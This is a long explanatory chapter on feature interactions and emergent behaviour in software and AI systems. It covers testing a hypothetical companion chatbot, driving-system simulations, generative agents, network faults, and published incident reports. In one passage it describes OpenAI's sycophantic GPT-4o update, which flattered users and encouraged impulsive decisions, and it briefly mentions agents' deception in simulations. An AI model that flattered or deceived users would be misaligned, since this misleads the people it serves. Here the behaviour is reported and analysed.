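Suppose the companion has ten switches, and the mood tracker is switch A and the memory is switch J in the six-test array above. Only test 4 has both on. As in the factorial experiment, the developers give every version the same nine days of history and send it neutral remarks.

The developers first need a way to recognise a failure. Testers call this the oracle problem, and Bryce and colleagues list three common solutions. The easiest is to see whether the program crashes, which is roughly what Halin and colleagues did. The second is to insert checks into the code for conditions that should always hold. The third is to calculate the right output from a formal model, as Kuhn and Okun did. Only the second suits the companion, because it doesn't crash and nobody has a formal model of a kind reply. The developers could check that "the reply to a neutral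 remark does not bring up a past sorrow", but only if they have thought of that condition.

The developers also need to repeat each test, because the language model's replies vary. In the invented experiment, 31% of sessions were gloomy with both components on, and at most 5% were gloomy otherwise. If the developers ran each test once, test 4 would pass more than two thirds of the time. If they instead ran 30 sessions per test and investigated any test with five or more gloomy sessions, they would miss a 31% rate about 2% of the time. They would also raise a false alarm about 2% of the time for a version whose true rate was 5%. The whole array would take 180 sessions.

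If test 4 is the only one to fail, the developers still have to find the pair responsible. Test 4 contains 45 pairs of settings, but 30 of them also occur in tests that passed, which leaves 15 candidates, including "tracker on, memory on". A factorial experiment on the most plausible pairs could then identify the cause. This reasoning assumes that no other component hides the fault. For example, if switch B were a filter that removed sad topics, a test with B on could pass even though it contained the harmful pair.

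The hardest part is deciding what to vary. A switch has two settings, but a user can write a message in countless ways, and no two users have the same history. Testers usually divide such inputs into classes and try one example from each. The developers might use three kinds of message (cheerful, neutral and sad) and three kinds of history (empty, mostly happy and mostly sad). They would be assuming that all neutral messages have the same effect. If the tracker scores "it is raining" as gloomy but "the train was late" as neutral, the test result could depend on which sentence they picked.

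Adding message and history to the array also raises the number of conditions for the gloom to four: the tracker, the memory, a sad history and a suitable message. A pairwise array might therefore not contain the harmful combination. The developers could test all 36 combinations of these four variables and use the array for the rest of the system. But they would have to suspect these four variables first, and they would have to include a history of nine days among the values they tried.

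## Simulation and automated search for behaviour that appears only over time

A nine-day history is an awkward value to put in a covering array because it depends partly on the assistant's own replies. Testers can choose the settings for the first day, but they usually have to run the assistant to find out what state it will be in on the ninth. Sometimes they can calculate that state instead.

### The companion as a loop

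Let mₜ be the mood score at turn t, where 0 is neutral and negative numbers are gloomy. Let rₜ be the average tone of the entries that the memory returns. The numbers in these equations are invented, like the assistant:

rₜ = c × mₜ

mₜ₊₁ = 0.8mₜ + 0.3rₜ

Here c measures how closely the memory matches its entries to the mood. In the second equation, the tracker carries over 80% of the current mood, and the tone of the memories adds to it by way of the assistant's replies. Putting the first equation into the second gives

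mₜ₊₁ = (0.8 + 0.3c) × mₜ

The number in brackets is the loop's gain. A bad mood fades if the gain is below 1 and deepens if it is above 1.

| c | Gain | Size of a bad mood after 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the memory ignores the mood) | 0.80 | 1% of the original |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 219% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 673% |

The threshold is c = 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67. Neither component looks dangerous by itself. The tracker alone lets a mood fade by a fifth every turn, and with c = 0.8 the memory returns entries that are milder than the mood they match. A short test of the whole assistant would not help much, because after one turn the difference between a gain of 0.95 and one of 1.04 would be too small to distinguish from noise in the mood scores.

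A gain below 1 can still cause trouble if something keeps pushing the mood down. If each turn also adds a fixed amount b, the mood settles at b / (1 − gain), which is 5b without the memory and 20b with c = 0.5. If a user's messages add −0.02 per turn, the mood score would settle at −0.4 with the memory, compared with −0.1 without it.

The algebra shows that the slide is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, but developers who had first seen it in a simulation, before anyone wrote down these equations, might well have called it that. A surprise in a simulation is therefore a good reason to look for a formula.

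The formula has its own limits. The developers would have to estimate its numbers from logs, and if they could only place c between 0.6 and 0.7, the gain would be between 0.98 and 1.01, so they could not tell whether it exceeds 1. A real mood score also has a lowest value, so the growth must eventually stop. The formula predicts only the mood, not which sorrow the assistant will bring up on a given day.

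### Searching for conflicts between driving features

A self-driving car is also a loop, since its commands change its speed and position, which change what its sensors report a moment later. Several features, a road and some weather make it far too complicated for one line of algebra. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, looked for conflicts by simulation, using two versions of a system from the Luxembourg company IEE. Both versions have the same four features:

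- cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead
- traffic sign recognition, which makes the car obey signs
- pedestrian protection, which brakes for people
- emergency braking, which brakes for other objects.

An integration component continually selects which feature's command reaches the brakes, throttle and steering. The two versions of the system use different rules for this selection. The researchers connected executable models of the features and the integration component to PreScan, a simulator that calculates how cars and pedestrians move. Each test is a list of nine values, including the starting speeds, the direction in which a pedestrian walks, the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of the fog. One run can take a few minutes, so testing every combination would take too long.

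Their program searches by a process like selective breeding. It starts with a varied set of tests, scores each one, keeps those that come closest to exposing a failure, and combines and alters them to make new ones. It does this for every pairing of a safety requirement with a branch of the integration component's rules. The score shows how far a test has got:

| Score | What the test has achieved |
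|---|---|
| Above 2 | It has not reached the branch |
| Above 1, up to 2 | It has reached the branch, but the integration component has not unsafely overridden the feature responsible for the requirement |
| Above 0, up to 1 | The component has unsafely overridden the feature, but the car still meets the requirement |
| 0 | The car has violated the requirement |

An override is unsafe if the car brakes less, or accelerates more, than the overridden feature commanded. The score changes gradually within each band, so it can guide the search before any collision is found. In the third band, for example, the score for pedestrian protection falls as the car gets closer to the pedestrian.

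The researchers compared this score with two simpler ones. One rewarded only reaching new branches, and the other also rewarded violating requirements but ignored overrides. Each search ran 20 times on each system, for 12 hours per run.

| What the search rewarded | Failures found, first system (average) | Failures found, second system (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Branches and violations | 2.1 | 2.8 |
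| Branches, overrides and violations | 5.9 | 7.2 |

All three searches covered every branch in every run. Branch coverage is a common measure of how thorough testing is, yet a search with full coverage usually found no failures in the first system.

The count is also strict, because a failure counted as a feature interaction only if the complete system violated a requirement and the responsible feature did not when run alone in the same scenario. This criterion is an experimental version of the logical definition from the telephone research.

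The researchers then showed IEE's engineers four randomly chosen failures. The engineers agreed that all four came from interactions, had not known about any of them, and could see how to change the rules. Their response is good evidence about those four failures and some evidence about the rest. Nobody knows how many failures the systems contained, so the share that the search missed is unknown. The counts stopped rising after about ten hours, but this may mean only that the search had found everything it could. The experiment used one search method throughout and compared ways of scoring tests, so it does not show how well random tests would have done.

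The score and the default rule of choosing the lowest speed both work only because slowing down is nearly always safer, and a companion assistant has no equivalent action.

### Repairing the rules

Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020) tried to fix such conflicts automatically in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*. In one of their examples, the car follows a faster car past a 50 km/h speed limit sign. The rules rank cruise control above sign recognition, so the car ignores the sign. Swapping the two rules is not enough, because the car also has to start slowing down before it reaches the sign.

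Their program, ARIEL, repairs a set of rules as follows:

1. It runs all the tests and notes which rules were in force at the moment of each failure, giving more weight to severe failures.
2. It picks a suspicious condition and changes a threshold or a comparison, or moves a rule up or down the order.
3. It runs all the tests again and stores the new version unless a stored one is better all round.
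4. It repeats this, starting from one of the stored versions, until a version passes every test.

ARIEL was tested on two driving systems with the same four features and 204 integration rules each. The first failed four of its nine tests and the second failed two of its seven. ARIEL repaired both systems in all 20 attempts, taking 5 hours on average for the first and 11 for the second. Within 16 hours, a random search that could make several changes at once fully repaired the first system in 12 of 20 attempts and the second in 5. A random search limited to one change never succeeded, and neither did genetic programming, a standard method that evolves a population of candidate repairs. The comparison is a little unfair to genetic programming, which completed at most two rounds in that time because running the tests takes 20 to 30 minutes per candidate.

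The study's unnamed partner company had engineers who knew both systems well. When asked for their own repairs, they nearly always proposed adding a rule for the failing situation. They preferred ARIEL's repairs when they saw them, because long lists of rules are hard to maintain and each new rule may cause new conflicts. However, ARIEL cannot add rules, so a person has to write any missing rule.

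"Repaired" here means that the system passes seven or nine tests. A new order of rules could still cause a conflict in a scenario that none of these tests covers. It would make sense to run the 2018 search again on the repaired rules, then alternate repair and search until the search finds nothing new.

### A party in Smallville

Language-model agents are harder to search, because their rules are mostly prose and their memories grow. Researchers have generally just run them and described what happened. The best-known example, *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), put 25 agents in a simulated town, Smallville, for two simulated days. Each agent has a short written personality, which goes into every prompt, and a log of what it has seen, done and thought. A retrieval function picks entries from the log by how recent, important and relevant they are.

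The researchers reported three kinds of emergent behaviour: news spread, relationships formed and agents coordinated their plans. One agent, Isabella Rodriguez, was planning a Valentine's Day party at a café. By the end of the simulation 12 other agents had heard about it, and five of them came. Four more expressed interest when asked but had made no plan to go.

Some of this behaviour came directly from the prompts. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024) notes that Isabella's profile already had her hosting the party, so she invited as many agents as she could. In repeated runs of the same town, the agents' activities closely followed their profiles and varied mostly in wording. A study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) found that generative agents did not readily spread information, true or false, "without deliberate encouragement",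 but it reported other behaviour as emergent, including deception and confrontation.

The party was therefore planned, and so in large part was the spreading of the invitation. The prompts did not specify which agents would hear of it, by what route, or which would attend. Those outcomes did come from running the system, but they are a more modest result than a town organising its own party. To make the claim easier to judge, the researchers could run a control in which they give an agent a piece of news with no instruction to share it and count how many others have heard it two days later.

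### Memories weighted towards bad events

A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, uses the same town for an exercise that comes close to the companion's fault. Two baristas, Dolores and Maeve, have matching personalities and work for a moody manager called Bernard. The only intended difference is in how Dolores's memory chooses entries:

score = recency + relevance + importance + V

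V is the strength of the emotion attached to a memory, from 0 to 1, multiplied by 1.5 if the emotion is negative. Maeve's memory leaves V out. If Dolores receives a compliment and an insult that both have a strength of 0.6 and are otherwise equal, the insult scores 0.3 higher, so she is more likely to recall it when she plans or reflects on her day. Her reflections then go into her memory too.

Van Duijn and colleagues write that such a parameter looks harmless in the component but can produce "dramatic changes in the agent's social behavior" over time, and that these changes are hard to predict from the design. They give no measurements because the chapter leaves the experiment for students to run. The direction of the change is not very surprising when the weight on bad memories has been increased, but its size might be.

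Students could get a cleaner result with a few changes. V also favours happy memories over neutral ones, so a better comparison would give Maeve the same formula with a multiplier of 1. The baristas work in the same café, where a gloomy Dolores may affect Maeve, so each should have her own run. Dolores, Maeve and Bernard are also characters in the television series *Westworld*, which very probably appears in the language model's training data. Swapping the two baristas' names would show whether that matters.

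In *PsychoAgent*, Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of emotional weighting on single replies. They wrote three scenarios, such as a quarrel over an unpaid electricity bill, each with 36 emotional memories, ten of them marked in advance as crucial to the conflict. One version of the agent shortlisted 30 memories by relevance and kept the ten with the highest emotional weight, which retrieved 93% of the crucial memories. The other kept the ten most relevant memories and retrieved 50% of the crucial ones.

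The test's design partly explains that gap. In the electricity scenario, every crucial memory has a higher emotional weight than any of the other 26, so sorting by weight was bound to favour the crucial ones. The small change in the replies is more interesting. Five raters, who did not know which version had written each reply, gave the first version an average of 4.76 out of 5 and the second 4.62, a difference that chance could explain.

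The loop calculation shows that an effect can be small on one reply and large over weeks, but this experiment cannot show whether that happens here. Its only longer run is a three-day story, with no comparison version, in which one character's stress rises from 3.0 to about 8.1 out of 10. Amanlou and colleagues recommend limiting how often a memory can return and letting unsupported emotional weights fade. In the companion, either change would probably lower c.

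*How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) provides better evidence about the effects of time. It simulates a population of agents that can cooperate or refuse to. With long memories, cooperation collapsed if the agents had been given personalities. Without personalities, agents running on Google's Gemini stayed broadly cooperative. The effect of a long memory therefore depended on another part of the prompt, which is the kind of pattern a factorial experiment is designed to detect. Analysis of the agents' text showed that they interpreted their accumulated memories more and more negatively.

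This is the published finding most similar to the companion's gloom. The bad memories may be a result of the loss of cooperation rather than its cause, because agents in a group that has stopped cooperating will have worse things to remember. Giving some agents neutral memories halfway through would help to show which came first.

### Emotions that carry over

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sentipolis*, added a lasting emotional state to the Smallville design. Each of their 25 agents has scores for pleasure, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control). Conversations change the scores, and new memories store the emotion of the moment. The scores drift back towards neutral with a half-life of 120 minutes, so each 20-minute step keeps

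2^(−20/120) = 0.89

of the current emotion. In the terms of the companion's equation, the loop through memory and conversation would have to put back about 11% at every step to keep a mood going.

The researchers removed four parts of the emotion system one at a time, using the language model Kimi K2, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the conversations from 0 to 10. The table gives the change in rating after each removal. (The original caption describes the subtraction the other way round, but the discussion reads the signs as they are here.)

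| Part removed | Emotional continuity | Believability | Empathy | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link between emotion and memory | −1.72 | −0.11 | +0.50 | +0.78 |
| Fading of emotions | +0.11 | −1.22 | +0.28 | +1.61 |
| Description of the emotion in words | −1.94 | +0.67 | +0.44 | +1.61 |
| Matching to human emotion labels | +0.29 | −1.41 | +0.35 | −0.18 |

Every part improved something but reduced empathy. Fu and colleagues see the drop in empathy as realistic, since people feeling a strong emotion are often less considerate. The ablations removed only one part at a time, so they cannot show whether the link to memory and the verbal description support continuity separately or only together.

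The choice of language model made a bigger difference. Compared with the original Smallville design, the emotion system raised the believability of agents running on GPT-5.2 by 35% to 85%, depending on the judge, and lowered it by 7% to 26% for agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suspect that the smaller model treats a description of an emotion as an instruction to act it out. Because the effect changed direction between models, it is a feature interaction on any scale of measurement. Developers who replace their language model should therefore retest the components around it.

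Fu and colleagues also found that the agents formed moderately distinct groups of friends. They suggest a feedback loop in which agents keep retrieving their most emotional encounters and so strengthen the same ties. This is plausible, but the ablations measured conversations, not friendships. One could test it by removing the link between emotion and memory and examining the groups again.

### Simulated users and the length of a run

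A simulation can only produce failures that are possible in its simulated world. To keep the runs simple, the 2018 driving study included one car ahead, one pedestrian and one sign, so it could not have found a conflict that needs two pedestrians. Testers also commonly fix what the surrounding traffic does and examine a single vehicle, according to *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026). The search method in that paper instead generates scenarios in which several autonomous vehicles react to one another, to find dangerous situations that the usual approach misses.

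The companion's user is like the other vehicle. With c = 0.5 and a scripted user, the gain is 0.95 and the gloom fades. If a real user becomes slightly sadder after a sad reply, adding 0.06 of the current mood each turn, the gain is 1.01 and the gloom grows. An error this small in the simulated user would reverse the test result.

Developers could have a second language model play the user, but it might be too pleasant. The agents without assigned personalities cooperated because Gemini tends to by default. Before relying on a simulated user, developers should compare it with real conversations. They should measure how much the tone of its messages changes after a sad reply, because a simulated user can have the right average mood and still react too weakly.

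Few studies in this field compare their simulations with real events. *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025) simulated how markets would react to new US tariffs, and the simulated markets moved in the same direction as the real ones. This result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding, because a guess about whether a single price will rise or fall is right about half the time.

The right length for a run depends on how quickly the system changes. The Sentipolis runs cover 12 simulated hours, or six half-lives of an emotion, which is long enough to see whether something sustains a mood. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that longer runs might show other effects, such as emotional fatigue or groups breaking up. Systems near their threshold need the longest runs because they change slowly. With a gain of 1.01 per turn, a bad mood is 22% deeper after 20 turns and takes about 70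 turns to double.

The gain can also change as the memory fills up. If c starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.02 a day as sad entries accumulate, it passes 0.67 during the ninth day. A test with a new memory would then pass even if it ran for a thousand turns on the first day. The companion's developers could instead load memories of various ages into the same assistant and estimate the gain for each, which would take a few hundred turns rather than several weeks. Kuroki and colleagues built their framework so that researchers can change an agent's memory, tools and personality separately, and they found that agents that carried memories over from an earlier environment behaved differently in the next.

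### Searching without a stated failure

The driving search worked because the engineers had written five safety requirements, such as "no collision with pedestrians", and the researchers could measure how close a simulation came to violating each one. A similar search for the companion could vary the user's messages over many days and score each conversation by how many of four successive stages it reaches: the memory stores a loss, a neutral message receives a low mood score, the memory returns the loss, and the assistant mentions it. But a developer could only write down these stages after working out the fault.

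The developers could search with less foresight by running pairs of conversations that are identical except for one early message, and looking for pairs in which the difference between the two mood scores keeps growing, which would indicate a gain above 1. Like the search for deadlocks in telephone features, this is a search for a general sign of trouble, so the developers don't have to specify grief, dogs or brothers in advance.

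The test would raise some false alarms, because certain early messages ought to have lasting effects. If a user writes on the first day that they never want to discuss their brother, the assistant should avoid the subject from then on. The test would also miss any fault that doesn't grow, such as an assistant bringing up the dog every Sunday but never more often.

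## Case reports from deployed systems

Users of a released system run into faults that its testers never thought to look for. When developers publish the cause of such a fault, outsiders can judge whether to call it emergent behaviour or a feature interaction. The older cases come from computer networks and the recent ones from chatbots and AI agents.

### Mogul's catalogue of misbehaving systems

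In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul predicted that unwanted emergent behaviour would become more common as software grew more complex and more connected. *Emergent (Mis)behavior* (2010), a post on a programmer's blog, quotes his working definition of emergent behaviour as behaviour that "cannot be predicted through analysis at any level simpler than" that of the whole system. His examples include London's Millennium Bridge, where the crowd's response to the bridge's movement affected that movement. Rushby notes that most of Mogul's examples come from networks and operating systems and involve poor performance or unfairness, not outright failure.

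In one case, the routers in a network fall into step. A router directs traffic, and it regularly sends its neighbours a list of the destinations it can reach. The figures here are invented, but the mechanism is the real one:

1. Each router sends its list every 120 seconds. Preparing a list, or processing one from a neighbour, takes 0.1 seconds.
2. After sending its list, a router restarts its timer, but only when it has finished processing any lists that arrived in the meantime.
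3. If two routers' timers run out at almost the same moment, each has two lists to deal with. They finish together, restart their timers together, and stay in step from then on.
4. A group of five routers has five lists to process, so its cycle lasts 120.5 seconds, while a lone router's lasts 120.1. The group therefore slips back by 0.4 seconds per cycle until it meets the next router, which joins it. If that router is 40 seconds behind, this takes 100 cycles, or a little over three hours.

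Once all the routers are synchronized, they process lists at the same time, and the network loses ordinary traffic at regular intervals. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) credits Floyd and Jacobson with modelling the process as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. The usual repair is to add a random amount to every timer, so that routers that synchronize fall out of step again.

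Every router follows its specification, and only a group of routers can be in step, so Kopetz and colleagues would probably call this synchronisation emergent. It is also an interaction between copies of one component, like the interaction between the two copies of Call ASAP.

Another of Mogul's cases, route flap damping, involves two different features. Engineers added damping to stop one unreliable link from flooding the internet with updates. A router adds penalty points to a route whenever it changes, ignores the route if the points pass a limit, and lets the points decay over time. The other feature searches for a replacement when a route fails. Routers try one alternative after another, and many of these depend on the same broken link.

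Route flap damping, which makes routers temporarily ignore unstable routes, can block a working route after a single link failure. Suppose a router adds 1,000 points to a route's score when the route is withdrawn and 500 when it changes. The router ignores the route once the score exceeds 2,000. The score halves every 15 minutes, and the router accepts the route again when it falls below 750. A single failure should add only 1,000 points, which is harmless. But if the search for another path produces three changes of route before the withdrawal, the total is 2,500. Even if the link recovers within seconds, the router will ignore the route for 15 × log₂(2,500/750) = 26 minutes. Mao, Govindan and colleagues described the effect in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* in 2002 and found it surprising, because people regarded damping as a major reason for the internet's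 stability.

In Ethernet capture, one of two busy machines sharing a cable can keep it for long periods, although both follow the same rule. If both transmit at once, their messages collide and each machine waits for a random number of time slots, 0 or 1 after a first collision, 0 to 3 after a second and 0 to 7 after a third. A machine that gets its message through goes back to the shortest range. If machine A wins the first contest and its next message collides with B's waiting one, A waits 0 or 1 slots and B waits 0 to 3. A then goes first with a probability of 5/8 and B with a probability of 1/8 (otherwise they collide again). If A wins that contest too, the probabilities for the next one become 13/16 and 1/16.

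Researchers had explained all three mechanisms before Mogul collected the cases. Students at Brown University who reviewed his paper for a course wondered whether it was about anything more than bugs. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, argued that the person who writes a system's software usually has an overall view of the system, so failing to predict its behaviour is just bad engineering. In the same discussion, James Tavares responded to many of the examples with "that's a bad design; someone should fix that bug". Mogul had warned readers against denying that a behaviour is emergent merely because they can explain it.

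Gomez's argument works for a program that one team writes, but it is weaker for the internet, where thousands of organisations run the routers and none of them designed the whole network. Tavares and Mogul are partly addressing different questions, since people today can explain a fault that nobody foresaw.

Mogul proposed two taxonomies, one for the forms that misbehaviour takes and one for its causes. The forms include livelock, in which programs keep acting but make no progress. The causes include massive scale, decentralised control, misconfiguration, unexpected loads and parts that do not combine well. One student objected that the list of causes mixes mistakes with goals, since engineers build systems to be large and decentralised. The rest of the research agenda covers ways to detect, diagnose, predict, reduce and test for such behaviour. Mogul's evidence is a set of anecdotes, so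 it shows that these faults happen but not how often.

The 2010 blog post is a small example of how the label can end an investigation early. A program for allocating bonds kept hanging under heavy load. Its programmer found where all the parallel threads were queuing, asked why innocent code should bring the system to a halt and, without finding the cause, attributed it to "something called emergent behaviour".

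*War Stories*, from the free textbook library LibreTexts, gives a later and more specific account of a similar fault in Autonet, an early computer network. Autonet sent every broadcast message up to a central point and then down to all the computers. If someone unplugged a computer and left its cable dangling, the cable reflected the message back. The network treated the reflection as a new broadcast and sent it up and down again, repeating this as fast as it could. The textbook uses the fault to teach a lesson about emergent properties, but the cable's reflection and the network's forwarding rule are enough to explain it.

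*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* describes getting stuck in a bad state as an emergent property of systems, sustained by feedback loops across components that are each correct. In one incident it cites from Hadoop, a data-processing system, a single missed "heartbeat" (the regular signal that a machine is still working) set off recovery work that interfered with the handling of heartbeats. The paper compares the problem to deadlock and, as with deadlock, looks for a solution in how work is scheduled. Calling the problem emergent does no harm here, because the paper also gives a mechanism and proposes a repair.

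### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), gave a single cause, that "we focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer explanation involving several changes.

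In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The weight of each signal therefore affects how the finished model behaves. The update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

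OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately before combining them, and in this case each had looked beneficial on its own. Its "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Memory made the effect worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

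Some invented numbers show how this could happen. The main signal scores a candid reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one. Two new signals each favour the flattering reply by 0.12. With either one added, the candid reply still leads by 0.08, but with both, the flattering reply leads by 0.04. Each change passes its own test and the combination fails, which meets the telephone engineers' definition of a feature interaction. But the effects on the score add up, so Lewes would have called the total a resultant. A team that recorded how far each change moved the score, and not just whether the replies were still acceptable, could have predicted the failure by subtracting both changes from the original lead.

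Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. This differs from Rushby's unanticipated requirement because OpenAI had written the requirement down but had no test for it. OpenAI released the update based on the good results and later called this the wrong decision.

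The company noticed the problem by monitoring early use and user feedback for two days. It changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday night, then restored the earlier version of the model over about 24 hours.

An interaction is a plausible explanation, but OpenAI has not published enough to confirm it. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so it shows only that the fault lay somewhere in the update. The feedback signal might have produced most of the sycophancy by itself, as the first statement implied. A factorial experiment on the three named changes would have required training eight versions of the model. That would have been expensive, but it would have separated these explanations.

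### Six causes behind two sets of complaints

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two similar accounts. The earlier one, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, covers August and September 2025, when users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's engineers eventually found three separate faults.

One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16%. Routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. The routing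 component was at fault from the start, but its interaction with the load balancing made misrouting up to twenty times as common.

Another bug was an ordinary configuration mistake on some servers that run on Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The engineers reversed the change, and the bug needed no further explanation.

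The third fault had a longer history. To choose the next token, the software finds the most probable ones, and on TPUs this calculation runs across several chips. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, which are more precise. Probabilities of 0.4001 and 0.4009, for example, are equal after rounding to the 16-bit format but different in 32 bits. Different steps could therefore rank different tokens as the most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token from the list of candidates. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 for the case it had noticed. In late August 2025 it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.

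The workaround had also been hiding a second bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests. The results could also depend on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. This reverses the usual definition of a feature interaction, because the component failed on its own and worked when the workaround was present. The evidence is strong because the engineers had a short program that reproduced the wrong results.

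Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups did not catch these faults. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still get the answer right. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with the change in load balancing, which looked routine.

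Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, again traces a vague decline to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because at the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse answers and much shorter waits, and users got the same results. Many disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. It was a trade-off that customers rejected, not an interaction or a fault in a component.

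The second change, on 26 March, concerned the model's record of its own reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this record in the conversation, so that the model can take account of why it made earlier edits. To save money when a user returned after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the older reasoning once. Because of a coding error, it did so at every later turn:

1. The user comes back after an hour, and the program marks the session as idle.
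2. It deletes all but the latest block of reasoning, as intended.
3. The mark stays in place, so the program does the same on the next turn and on every turn after that.
4. The model keeps working with less and less record of its reasons. It repeats itself and makes odd choices of tool.
5. Each deletion also prevents the system from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

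The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. An unrelated change in how the program displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers did not see it even when they tested the public version. They needed more than a week to find the cause, which was one piece of code that did something every time when it should have done it once. Anthropic places the bug "at the intersection of" three parts of the system, which explains why it was hard to find.

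The third change does look like an interaction in Anthropic's account. After weeks of testing showed no sign of harm, the company added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions on 16 April, alongside the release of a new model, Opus 4.7. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic says it hurt the quality of code "in combination with other prompt changes". When engineers removed lines one at a time and used a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the line on 20 April.

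Like other one-at-a-time ablations, this one cannot show that the line would have been harmless without the other changes, and Anthropic published no result for that case. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, so a simpler possible explanation is that a strict word limit lowers the quality of its work whatever the other instructions are.

In four of these six cases, one component failed to do its own job. In three of the four, another part of the system then affected how far the fault spread or how long it stayed hidden. Load balancing spread the routing error, an old workaround hid the compiler bug for about eight months, and a display change hid the deleted reasoning from the people testing it. Interactions seem to have mattered more in detecting these faults than in causing them. Each time symptoms overlapped, users experienced one vague decline, and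 a team that treated it as a single emergent problem would have looked for one cause when there were three.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026, and people soon described its contents as emergent behaviour. Within days the agents had apparently founded a religion about crustaceans, written manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Security researchers then found an exposed database showing that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's 1.5 million agents. Journalists at 404 Media found that people could also post directly as any agent.

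Researchers disagree about how much humans were involved in Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats it as a society of agents that interact without human users. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that each agent's owner writes files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules, and compares the agents to programmable personas. On that view, a post about machine consciousness might reflect the owner's files more than the agents' society.

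In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate the two influences by the timing of posts. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore calculated each agent's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give about 0.16. Gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 9, 0.5 and 10.2 hours have the same average but give about 1.15.

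Li counted values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts were autonomous, 54.8% were under human influence and the rest were unclear. The other agents, out of 55,932 in total, had too few posts to be included. Li also looked at who first posted about six topics that had spread widely. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one followed from the design of the site, and one was mixed.

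The lower threshold probably misses many autonomous agents. If an agent wakes on schedule and posts with probability p each time, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). To score below 0.5, it has to post more than three quarters of the times it wakes. An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71 and counts as unclear, even if no human interferes. The upper threshold is safer because this formula never exceeds 1, but an unreliable computer or a changed schedule could still push an agent above it.

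A 44-hour shutdown let Li check the method. When the site reopened, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. This fits the idea that their owners were paying close attention, though an attentive owner does not necessarily write the posts. The shutdown can also distort the measure. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, but one 44-hour gap among 20 normal ones raises its score to 1.44, so the gap must be excluded. The other checks gave the method little support, as promotional language and similar signs of human involvement had no significant association with timing. Li takes this to mean that timing and these signs measure different kinds of influence, but it could also mean that one of the measures is poor.

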